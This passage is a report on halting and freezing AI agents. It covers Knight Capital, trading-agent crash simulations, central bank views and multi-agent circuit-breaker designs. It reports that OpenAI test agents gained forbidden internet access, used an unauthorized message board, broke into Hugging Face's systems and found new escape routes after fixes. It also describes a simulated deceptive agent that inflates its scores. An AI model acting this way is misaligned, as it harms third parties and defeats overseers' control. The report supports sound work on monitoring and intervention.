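The two studies probably differ because a false alarm does much less harm in the detective game. If agents win 60 percent of games, a needless restart replaces a promising game with a new one that they have about a 60 percent chance of winning. Random restarts would waste time but hardly change the success rate, so a monitor only slightly better than chance can help. Even Barbi and colleagues' worst monitor raised Qwen's success rate by about two points. On HotPotQA, the interrupted agent had to continue the same run with a warning that it was probably wrong,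 and random interruptions did real damage.

Restarting is also close to running a task twice, which Vasudev and colleagues calculated was the better option. But the two studies also used different agents and tasks, and neither isolates the cause. All of these models are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, which may handle interruptions better. Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring *p*, *r* and *q* on 50 to 100 tasks before turning intervention on.

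The detective game also shows that a freeze can be too narrow. When Barbi and colleagues reset only the agent that had set off the alarm, Qwen's success rate was 56.6 percent, compared with 59.8 percent with no intervention and 70.1 percent with a full reset. The most common problem behind the alarms was false information in the conversation, and resetting one agent left it there for both agents to read.

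### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Much of the delay can come after people have noticed the problem. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US stock trading, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new software on seven of the eight servers in the firm's order router. The eighth still had old code that no longer counted the shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests.

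The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of others it didn't own.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, before the first bad trade, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that identified the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

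When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Staff tried to find the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code there too.

Disconnecting the router didn't require knowing the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under the SEC's market access rule (SEC, 2013).

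The loss doesn't fit the exponential formula, because the router's output didn't feed back into itself. But it averaged about $10 million a minute, so a slow response was expensive even without doubling. At that rate, a stop after five minutes would have left a loss of perhaps $50 million.

### The OpenAI agents incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and OpenAI's technical report.

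| Date | What the companies noticed and did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using an unauthorized message board and gaining forbidden internet access. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace the activity to a hacking test and decide not to stop it. |
| July 5 | After an outage, another alert leads OpenAI to take a compromised internal service offline. |
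| July 7 | The tests resume. |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, which it detected and contained earlier that week. It doesn't yet know whose agents were responsible. |
| July 19 | A new alert at OpenAI starts the investigation that uncovers the agents' activity. OpenAI begins to stop the tests. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and starts wider containment. |
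| July 23 | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from that family. |

Containment came 23 days after the June alert and nine days after the break-in began. A faster sensor would not have changed the outcome on June 27. The alert had already fired, and staff decided to let the test continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. The leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

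OpenAI also restarted the tests too easily. It fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed after two days, but by July 8 the agents had found another way to reach the internet. An earlier stop might therefore only have postponed the attack, unless OpenAI had also checked before restarting that the agents would no longer try to get out.

OpenAI later ran the automatic review system from its products on some of the runs, and the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. Its value as a trigger also depends on how many harmless runs it would have flagged. OpenAI now plans to use much more computing power to monitor its models' written reasoning, so that it can intervene sooner. The agents had moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

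### Triggers that don't wait for damage

Knight's fault was far easier to see in its orders than in market prices. The router received 212 orders and sent out millions, but Knight had no control that compared the two. Such a check could have fired on the first share beyond a customer's order. A healthy router should almost never exceed an order, so the check would have caused few false halts, and *D* in CUSUM would have been very large.

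Prices were a poorer signal. Of the 154 stocks, the SEC counted only 37 whose price moved more than 10 percent and in which Knight made more than half of the trades. A 10 percent price trigger would probably have missed most of the affected stocks.

An agent's rate of action is less informative than a mismatch like Knight's. An agent may send more orders because of a fault or a busy morning, and a threshold high enough to allow for busy mornings will miss a slow fault. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, spread over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. That rate might not look unusual for a group of software agents. A useful trigger there would have had to depend on what the agents were doing, not just how often they acted.

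Mandatory delays instead slow the growth of harm. Suppose each round of a feedback loop takes one second, and a rule makes every agent wait so that each round takes five. Harm that doubled every 30 seconds now doubles every 150, so if stopping it takes two minutes, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in that time instead of 16.

The benefit disappears if the delay in stopping comes from gathering evidence about the agents' own actions, because that evidence also arrives five times more slowly. In the earlier example, CUSUM would need about 690 seconds instead of 138, and the harm would still grow 24-fold. Slowing the agents gives people more time to decide and messages more time to travel, but it doesn't reduce the harm done while evidence accumulates. Because it also slows useful work, it is most suitable for actions that nobody can undo, such as a large payment or the accusation in the detective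 game.

A hard limit that software checks before each action doesn't depend on detecting a malfunction. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. If Knight had linked the account's $2 million limit to its order entry, as the market access rule broadly required, the router would have reached the limit in about a second. At the same percentage loss, a $2 million position would have cost Knight about $140,000.

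Such a limit has to count orders that have been sent but haven't traded yet, which Knight's existing position limits left out. If trade reports arrive half a second late and positions grow by $2.5 million a second, a limit that counts only completed trades lets the firm overshoot by $1.25 million. Knight also capped how far an order's price could be from the market's, but the cap didn't apply to customers' pre-opening orders for the opening auction, which included all 212 orders that caused the loss.

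Hard limits also block legitimate large orders. If a firm sets them high enough for its busiest day, a faulty agent can trade up to the same limits on every other day. Like the brokers' limits in section 2, they don't stop many agents from selling too much between them. Only a trigger that measures the agents' combined activity would detect that.

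## Halting AI trading agents in a simulated market

Wang and Saxena tested several controls on populations of LLM trading agents. They measured how three language models respond to market news, then let up to 800 agents that respond the same way trade in a simulated market. A price-triggered freeze on the agents' orders prevented almost all the damage the agents would otherwise have done. A version of LULD, the pause that US exchanges apply to single stocks, prevented much less of it.

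An initial review covered 15 published designs for LLM trading agents. None of the papers described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model. Seven of the designs came with code, but none of it enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, a design in which several LLMs play analysts, researchers and a trader, a single decision took about four minutes.

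### How three models respond to bad news

Wang and Saxena asked GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash what to do with 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon Mobil. Each request listed recent prices and the profit or loss so far. The price had changed by −6 to +6 percent in the last five minutes, and the shares were either newly bought or 3 percent below their purchase price. Half of the requests also contained an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. Each model answered all 108 combinations three times.

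After the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77 percent of the time. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the 300 shares. The results were much the same with other bad news, such as a chief executive's resignation, and with a longer prompt that included analysts' summaries and advice from a risk manager.

The models differed more when there was no news. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold after large falls if its shares were already at a loss, and did so in 89 percent of cases after a 6 percent drop. Gemini often bought after a fall if its shares were new, but sometimes sold if they were at a loss. Agents that follow DeepSeek can therefore both start a crash and deepen one that began elsewhere, while agents that follow Luna can only start one.

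The researchers also showed the models four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. All three models sold all their shares in response to the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes in 2000. Luna almost always held its shares after a tweet from the hacked Associated Press account in 2013 and a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023, usually saying the news needed confirmation, while DeepSeek and Gemini sold at least 90 percent of the time.

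Those figures for the 2013 tweet come from a version that replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President." With the name left in, Gemini sold only 28 percent of the time, and most of its other answers mentioned the hack or called the item a hoax. It seems to have recalled the event rather than assessed the claim, and recall would not help against a new hoax.

### The market and its shocks

The simulated market trades one stock for an hour in steps of one second. The stock is always worth $100, so any lower price is a mistake. Each second, the price changes by

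Δ*p* = *λ* × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise.

The price impact *λ* starts at $0.0004 per share and can rise fivefold when the past minute has been volatile. The simulation includes this rise because liquidity thinned in the same way in 2010. The noise has a standard deviation of one cent. *Value traders* buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100, and sell when it is above.

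These numbers make it easy to check how far steady selling should push the price. It falls until the value traders buy as fast as others sell, so selling *s* shares a second lowers it by about *s*/80 dollars. Three shocks, each starting at minute ten, show the pattern:

| Shock | Size | Fall without any agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | The report of an SEC investigation, which reaches 14 in 15 agents on average | 0.1% |
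| Small sell program | 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second | 2.6% |
| Large sell program | 220,000 shares over five minutes, or 733 a second | 9.2% |

Each agent manages 300 shares for one investor and decides every 240 seconds, the delay measured for TradingAgents. The agents' decision times are staggered. Agents buy or sell with the probabilities found in the first experiment, and each sale is a single order for the agent's whole position.

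Wang and Saxena ran every setting 50 times and averaged the drawdown, the deepest fall below $100. They used the same 50 sets of random noise and shocks for every setting, so a difference between two settings comes from the agents or the controls.

### From a headline to a crash

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5 percent. The fake headline caused a flash crash in 2 percent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30 percent with 150, 92 percent with 200, and 100 percent with 300 or more. Results for the other two models were within 8 percentage points of these.

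The small sell program sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes and lowers the price by 2.6 percent. A population of 400 agents holds the same number of shares, but its orders arrive within four minutes. If 14 in 15 agents sell, they sell about 470 shares a second, which should lower the price by $5.80. The average drawdown was 9.6 percent because the orders also bunch together. When volatility is high, one 300-share order can move the price by up to 60 cents, and several may arrive before the value traders have bought much.

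The price usually recovers within minutes, as it did in the 2010 flash crash, but investors whose agents sold near the bottom don't get their money back. With 400 agents, these investors lost an average of 5.2 percent of their holdings. Someone who sold borrowed shares before posting the headline would make a profit without hacking any agents.

Agents can worsen a sell-off even when no one plants a headline. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the small sell program turned into a flash crash in 94 percent of runs, because falling prices led the agents to sell too. The price drop from the large program grew from 9.2 percent to 17.3 percent with 400 DeepSeek agents and to 23.7 percent with 800. Luna agents made no difference to either program.

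The figures for price-driven selling are less certain than those for the headline because each is based on nine answers per market situation. When the researchers resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the small program into a crash ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The drawdown with 400 DeepSeek agents in the large program varied much less, from 15.8 to 18.1 percent.

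When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the drawdown in the large program rose from 17.3 to 35.9 percent. The value traders had less time to absorb one wave of sales before the agents saw the lower price and sold again. A faster language model therefore doesn't remove the need for a fast way to halt the agents from outside the model.

### Why the exchange pause didn't start

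The simulated LULD has the same 5 percent band and 15-second wait as the real rule for large companies. Wang and Saxena tested the fake headline with 200 and 400 agents for each of the three models, and none of the 300 runs had a trading pause.

The cause is the band's lag behind a steady fall, which section 2 described. The agents' orders arrive over about four minutes, and by then most of the five-minute window that sets the band consists of lower prices. Suppose the price falls steadily by $2 a minute from $100:

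| Minutes of falling | Price | Five-minute average | Lower edge of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $98.00 | $99.80 | $94.81 |
| 2 | $96.00 | $99.20 | $94.24 |
| 3 | $94.00 | $98.20 | $93.29 |
| 4 | $92.00 | $96.80 | $91.96 |

A stock can fall 8 percent over four minutes without touching the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) price band, although a sudden 5 percent drop would reach the edge at once. In the simulation with 400 DeepSeek agents and LULD switched on, the price fell 8.2 percent. The band made the crash slightly smaller but never paused trading. It also didn't pause trading in any of 1,500 runs with the historical hoaxes.

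The finding of zero pauses depends somewhat on how the band moves. In the simulation, the band follows the average continuously, but on US exchanges the reference price changes only when the average has moved by at least 1 percent. In the example above, the reference price would still be $99 just before the third minute. That would put the lower edge at $94.05, which the stock would touch when it was down 6 percent. The actual rule might therefore have paused trading in some of these runs.

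Other details, however, would make a halt less likely. The real reference price is an average of trades, so it drops faster if most of the trading happens during the fall. A stock this thinly traded would also often be in neither of the large-company indexes, and its band would then be twice as wide.

LULD did better against the large sell program, where the price drops faster. It paused trading twice per run on average, and with 400 DeepSeek agents it reduced the drawdown from 17.3 to 12.9 percent.

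### Freezing the agents' orders

Wang and Saxena's preferred trigger also measures the price, but over one minute. If the price falls in that time by more than three times its normal one-minute standard deviation, software outside the models blocks all new orders from the agents for ten minutes. The value traders and sell programs keep trading.

The researchers tested this order freeze alongside hard limits and a news check. The hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent of a full position. The news check lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The table gives the average drawdown in percent with 400 agents. Where the models differ, the values are in the order DeepSeek / Gemini / Luna.

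| Controls | Fake headline | Small sell program | Large sell program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| None | 9.6 / 9.5 / 9.6 | 6.7 / 4.6 / 2.6 | 17.3 / 10.8 / 9.2 |
| LULD, DeepSeek only | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| News check | 0.1 | 6.7 / 4.6 / 2.6 | 17.3 / 10.8 / 9.2 |
| Hard limits | 3.6 | 3.3 / 3.3 / 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Order freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Order freeze and hard limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
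| All three | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The order freeze is the only control that works against all three shocks on its own. Hard limits respond too late to the fake headline because the agents sell before any of them has lost money, and 6 percent of those runs still crashed. The news check doesn't stop selling triggered by prices, and it can fail when a second outlet copies the first. When it missed the fake headline for half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88 percent of runs, unless the order freeze and hard limits were also on.

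The order freeze and LULD are not quite comparable, because the order freeze is far more sensitive. One-cent noise adds up to a standard deviation of at most 8 cents over a minute, so three standard deviations are at most about 23 cents, or 0.23 percent of the price, compared with LULD's 5 percent band. The order freeze also leaves the value traders free to buy, whereas LULD stops everyone. If an exchange paused a stock for all traders after every 0.23 percent fall, the stock would be paused most of the time.

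The same sensitivity causes false halts. A single 300-share order moves the price by 12 cents in a quiet market, so two sales in the same minute are about enough to trigger a halt. In an hour without any shock, 400 DeepSeek agents triggered 0.6 halts on average, and 400 Gemini agents, which trade more, triggered 2.4. Luna agents don't trade in calm hours. At ten minutes each, these halts would keep the Gemini agents out of the market for about 24 minutes of an average calm hour.

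Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced the false halts to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour. With the hard limits also on, the drawdown in each shock stayed within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents, so the change had little downside in the simulation. But real prices make large moves more often than the simulated noise does, and more often than a normal distribution implies, so the same thresholds would probably fire more often in a real market.

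### Stopping an agent or selling its shares

Many investors use a stop-loss, which sells a position when its loss reaches a set level. The version tested in this market had the same 3 percent threshold as the hard limit above, but it sold the agents' shares instead of stopping the agents. With it in place, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half.

The sales trigger one another, like the chains of stop orders in section 2. Portfolio insurance had the same flaw in 1987. If all 400 agents sell within a few seconds, the sale of their 120,000 shares lowers the price by $48, even at the calm-market value of *λ*.

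The order freeze did not help here, because Wang and Saxena let stop-loss sales bypass it. With the freeze on, the large sell program still ended in collapse in all 150 runs. A firm that adds an emergency freeze therefore has to check which of its automatic orders the freeze covers.

Stopping an agent leaves its owner holding the shares. That is harmless if the price is about to return to $100, but if the bad news is true, the owner might prefer to sell. Wang and Saxena tested the second case by lowering the stock's true value by 8 percent. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price another 9.6 to 11.1 percent below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind people who held the stock. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1 percent of its new value.

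The conclusion that a halt does not trap investors in a falling stock holds for a single drop that value traders recognize immediately. If the company's prospects worsened in several steps over a day, a frozen agent's owner might have to hold the stock through each one while others sold.

### Testing the assumptions

Much of the result depends on the value traders, who know the true value and never run out of money or become too afraid to buy. In May 2010, many real buyers withdrew, partly because their own systems had paused. When the researchers halved the value traders' buying, the large sell program lowered the price by 18.4 percent without agents and by 31.6 percent with 400 DeepSeek agents. The freeze still removed the agents' share of the drop, but it can't bring back buyers who have left.

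The simulated market is also thin. Selling $12 million of stock over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6 percent, which would be a large drop for Microsoft or JPMorgan, the companies in the models' requests. A deeper market takes more agents to crash. One five times as deep took 1,500 agents, holding $45 million of stock between them. Robinhood has about 100 times that many agentic accounts, but the 1,500 would all have to hold the same stock and respond like the same model to cause a crash.

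Timing made the largest difference. When each agent had its own cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, orders were more spread out, and 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 percent of headline runs, but 600 agents crashed it in 97 percent. Real agents don't share a clock, so this version is probably more realistic than the main one.

Splitting sales into smaller orders helped in much the same way. When each agent sold in four parts over one cycle, 200 agents no longer caused any crashes after the headline, but 400 still caused a crash in every run.

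All the agents in the main version follow answers to one prompt. Another version used five investor types, including a day trader and a buy-and-hold saver. With this mix, 200 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in 4 percent of headline runs, down from about 92 percent, though 400 still crashed it every time. The mix also created a new problem because its momentum traders sold into falling prices. Luna agents had never amplified the small sell program, but with the five types the program led to a crash in every run.

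A further check used live decisions instead of the table of measured answers. GPT-5.6 Luna decided separately for each agent in the ten minutes after the headline, using prices that the other agents had already moved. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents, the same as with the table.

The most important assumption for policy is that the freeze covers every agent. If the brokers of half of 400 agents did not apply it, 200 agents could still sell, which is enough for a crash in 92 percent of headline runs. The freeze also has to prevent another crash after it ends. The simulated agents did not cause one when they returned, but a real agent might still have the headline in its memory and sell as soon as it could.

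### When agents know what a stock is worth

The case for freezing agents is weaker if they make prices more accurate. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do in another simulated market, which runs for 100 rounds. The true value starts at $100, jumps to $120 after a third of the rounds and drops to $90 after two thirds. Some traders are LLM agents, which see an estimate of the true value. The rest buy and sell at random.

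Prices followed the true value more closely as LLM agents replaced random traders. When every trader was an agent, the average gap between price and value was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models ranked in the same order by how strongly they traded on a given gap.

A freeze would make prices in this market much less accurate. Stopping the agents for five rounds just after the asset's value jumps to $120 would keep the price about $20 too low for those rounds, adding $1.00 to the average gap between price and value over the whole run. A trigger based on price changes could easily fire then, because well-informed agents buy quickly and together.

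Ross and colleagues then gave each agent eight misleading comments in every round, claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all the traders were LLM agents, the gap between price and value rose to between five and seven times its level with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction just 42 percent of the time.

Agreement between agents is useful when their information is right and harmful when it is wrong. Ross and colleagues explain why adding more agents doesn't cancel the errors. Take the part of each agent's trading that is not a response to the gap between price and value. If it has variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *ρ* between agents, the variance of the average over *N* agents is

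(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

Only the first term shrinks as *N* grows. In a test of seven models, the variance was 0.021 for a single model and 0.010 of that remained however many were combined, so even an unlimited mix would remove only about half. More capable models made more similar errors, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. A regulator therefore can't rely on competition between AI companies to keep agents from selling together. Wang and Saxena's results are consistent with this, since an equal mix of their three models still crashed the market in 92 percent of headline runs with 200 agents.

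The two studies differ in whether anyone besides the LLM agents corrects prices. Ross and colleagues compare the agents with random traders, so the agents are the only source of accurate prices and any halt looks harmful. In Wang and Saxena's market, value traders also correct prices, so freezing the agents does no harm. Real markets are somewhere in between. A freeze will do little harm while LLM agents are a small share of a stock's trading, but the harm will grow as they replace the people and programs that now keep prices accurate.

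### What central banks are considering

The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, has become more concerned about trading agents. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of its Financial Policy Committee, told members of Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons). He mentioned herding, in which many traders make the same move at once, as something to watch.

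Parliament's Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected the charge in a letter published in April 2026 and pointed to its simulations of herding.

Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, went further that June in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech to central bankers. She asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether designers could build public policy goals into the agents' objectives. She raised both as research questions and did not propose a rule.

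Breeden's condition that the models be faulty does not cover the danger in the simulations, where Wang and Saxena's agents read the news and traded on it as designed. In November 2026, the Financial Policy Committee noted that problems could arise even if each system followed its intended objectives, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). A guardrail that required proof of a fault would miss such problems.

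A halt can stop the whole market or only the agents. A market-wide halt is simpler to enforce, but in Wang and Saxena's market it would also have stopped the value traders, who ended each crash. An agent-only freeze requires brokers and exchanges to know which orders come from agents. Business Quarter reports that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority. An agent-only freeze could use the same records.

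Better evidence may come from Project Logos, a joint project of the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes LLM agents acting as portfolio managers in a simulated market while researchers observe them. According to the project's poster, its aims include comparing these agents with simpler rule-based ones, studying how agents amplify stress, and testing interventions. The comparison would be particularly useful because Wang and Saxena's simulation doesn't show how much of the danger is specific to language models, since any 400 programs that sold everything on the same signal would cause a similar crash.

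Hall's tone had changed by November 2026. He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had shown that both single agents and groups of agents are hard to control.

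Use is still modest at large firms. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial firms, 46 percent of respondents had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter. These figures cover all of a firm's activities, not just trading.

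Professional traders expect to keep their jobs for some time, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). They have an obvious interest in that forecast, though the survey broadly supports it for now. Neither source covers the retail investors who already let agents trade through brokers such as Robinhood. Each agent in Wang and Saxena's market managed $30,000 for one such investor, so the first real test of these controls may come from small accounts rather than large trading desks.

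## Freezing individual agents in AI systems

The order freeze in Wang and Saxena's market stopped every AI agent at once, which made sense because the agents were all selling for the same reason. In other systems, agents write code, answer customers or buy supplies, and often only a few of them misbehave. Several recent designs therefore begin with mild measures against individual agents and stop the whole system only as a last resort.

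### Designs that escalate

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a closed online market in which AI agents hire and pay one another. They worry that a group of agents could do damage that no single agent could. The market's circuit breakers would respond to signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of the resources, or a burst of newly created software tools.

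The proposal's mildest response raises the cost of each transaction, or limits how many requests a very active agent or one part of the market can send. The strongest pauses all non-essential activity until someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. This is a stricter condition for resuming than a stock exchange's timed halt. The proposal sets no numerical thresholds.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop that could form among shopping agents. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and many agents switch their users to it. If the surge in demand leads the insurer to raise its price, the agents all move to the next cheapest insurer, which then raises its price too. Reid and colleagues propose a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect, along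 with monitoring of the whole agent population that could slow or pause agents when too many act alike.

A delay gives people time to respond, but a delay of the same length for every agent doesn't spread out their actions. If 10,000 agents see a price cut in the same minute and all wait ten minutes, they all switch in the same minute. With random delays of up to 20 minutes, about 500 would switch each minute, and the later ones could reconsider if the price rose. Wang and Saxena's agents caused far fewer crashes when each kept its own schedule.

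Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, worked out the steps of escalation in more detail. (MAS stands for multi-agent systems.) The agents learn by reinforcement, which means that they adjust their behavior to earn more reward. Software tracks quantities such as how unequally the rewards are spread, and a version of the CUSUM test from section 5 raises an alarm when one of them drifts too far. The software then estimates which agents contributed most to the problem and responds in stages:

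| Response | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | Any alarm | Lowers the rewards of the agents most responsible for 25 steps |
| Policy patch | Two penalties for the same agent within 100 seconds | Adds a small neural network that blocks the agent's forbidden choices |
| Link throttling | Suspected collusion | Weakens communication between the suspected agents |
| "Yellow flag" | Three separate alerts within 300 seconds | Freezes learning rates throughout the system and alerts a human operator |

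The yellow flag freezes agents' learning rates, so they stop changing but keep acting on what they have already learned. It can therefore keep a bad habit from spreading but not end it. The flag clears automatically when the rate of rule violations falls below its own seven-day average. After a week with many violations, that average is high, so learning could resume while violations are still common.

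The alarm level has a similar weakness. It rises whenever alarms exceed a target rate, and the detector can't distinguish true alarms from false ones, so frequent real violations would make it less sensitive.

Alqithami simulated 324 combinations of conditions in 87,480 runs. Compared with ordinary learning agents, the framework reduced the share of rule-breaking interactions in 96 percent of the combinations, but the median reduction was only 11.9 percent. The agents' overall welfare hardly changed. The median detection delay was 71 steps, and a quarter of the violations took 177 steps or more to detect. These figures cover the framework as a whole, so they don't show how much the yellow flag contributed.

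### How SWARM scores an interaction

*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) measures the losses caused by freezing agents in SWARM, a simulation in which agents propose interactions to one another and accept or reject them. Each run has 20 epochs of 15 steps.

Nobody in the simulation can observe directly whether an interaction did good or harm. The software estimates this from four signals, each between −1 and 1: progress on the task, the amount of rework, problems found by checkers or in the use of tools, and the change in the other agent's engagement. Progress has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. The weighted sum is a score *v*, which the software converts into a probability *p* that the interaction was beneficial:

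*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−2*v*)).

Here are two examples, one smooth and one troubled:

| | Smooth interaction | Troubled interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Rework | 1 (none) | −0.4 (one round) |
| Checks and tool use | 1 (no problems) | 0.4 (one rejection) |
| Change in engagement | 0 | 0 |
| Score *v* | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Probability *p* of being beneficial | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Toxicity, 1 − *p* | 0.19 | 0.42 |
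| Expected gain to the two agents | 1.43 | 0.74 |
| Expected harm to others | 0.38 | 0.84 |

A run's toxicity is the average of 1 − *p* over all accepted interactions. The gains in the table use the baseline scenario, in which the two agents together gain 2 points from a beneficial interaction and lose 1 from a harmful one. They split the expected gain equally, and the software then subtracts taxes and penalties and adds a bonus for reputation. Welfare is in effect the sum of these payoffs over all agents and the whole run.

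The circuit breaker tracks each agent's recent toxicity. It freezes an agent for a set number of epochs if that toxicity exceeds the threshold or if the agent accumulates too many violations.

The welfare measure mostly leaves out harm to others, which is a serious gap. The troubled interaction does more expected harm than it earns, yet preventing it with a freeze would lower measured welfare. Aiersilan and Savitt describe only one of their seven scenarios as counting part of this harm against the agents. In a separate test where they varied the share counted, welfare was 262 points when none of the harm counted and 97 when half counted against each of the two agents, so that all of it was counted exactly once.

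Since *v* can't exceed 1, *p* can't exceed 0.88, and even a flawless interaction has a toxicity of 0.12. SWARM AI Research, the project behind the simulation, treats toxicity above 0.3 as a sign of serious problems. But Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that they haven't calibrated the formula against human judgments, so a toxicity of 0.3 doesn't mean that 30 percent of real interactions would be harmful.

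### Why the tightest threshold did worst

Aiersilan and Savitt tried five thresholds. They seem to have used their "strict governance" scenario, since the result at 0.35 matches that scenario's result exactly. The scenario has three honest agents, two opportunists that make little effort, a deceptive agent that inflates its scores and an adversary that tries to do harm. Each figure is the average of five runs, followed by the standard deviation between runs.

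| Threshold | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 ± 0.009 | 38.2 ± 3.5 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 ± 0.011 | 108.5 ± 12.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 ± 0.006 | 143.9 ± 11.3 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 ± 0.008 | 147.0 ± 11.7 |
| 0.80 | 0.327 ± 0.008 | 147.0 ± 11.7 |

The tightest threshold, 0.20, had the lowest welfare and the highest toxicity. Aiersilan and Savitt write that thresholds below 0.35 sharply reduce welfare "for minimal toxicity gains," but their table shows no reduction in toxicity, which was clearly higher at 0.20 than at 0.35.

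This probably happened because the tightest threshold froze honest agents too, though that is an inference from the paper's other figures. In a separate check, honest agents had an average *p* of 0.74, or a toxicity of 0.26. A threshold of 0.35 would leave most of them alone and remove worse agents. At 0.20, even the average honest agent is over the threshold, so the breaker freezes both good and bad agents and no longer improves the mix. Toxicity at 0.20 was close to its level at the loosest thresholds, while welfare was only about a quarter as high. The figure for honest agents is a rough guide because the same check gives adversaries an average *p* of 0.098, below the formula's minimum of 0.12.

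Total harm was probably still lowest at 0.20, since there must have been far fewer interactions, though switching the system off would reduce it further.

The identical results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.80 suggest that toxicity never triggered a freeze at either setting. If so, those results are a baseline without the freeze. Compared with that baseline, a threshold of 0.35 reduced toxicity by 8 percent and welfare by 26 percent. If the number of interactions fell by about as much as welfare, total expected harm fell by about a third.

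Changing the threshold can't fix a signal that agents can fake. In SWARM, an agent that makes no progress can still score 0.6 by avoiding rework and rejected checks and keeping its partner fully engaged. Its *p* is then 0.77, slightly better than the honest average. Lowering the threshold would therefore freeze the typical honest agent before this one.

### Does strict governance cost 40 percent for nothing?

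The paper's main claim about governance is that the strict scenario had the same toxicity as a baseline without controls but 40 percent less welfare. However, the two scenarios differ in much more than their controls:

| | Baseline | Strict governance |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunists | 1 | 2 |
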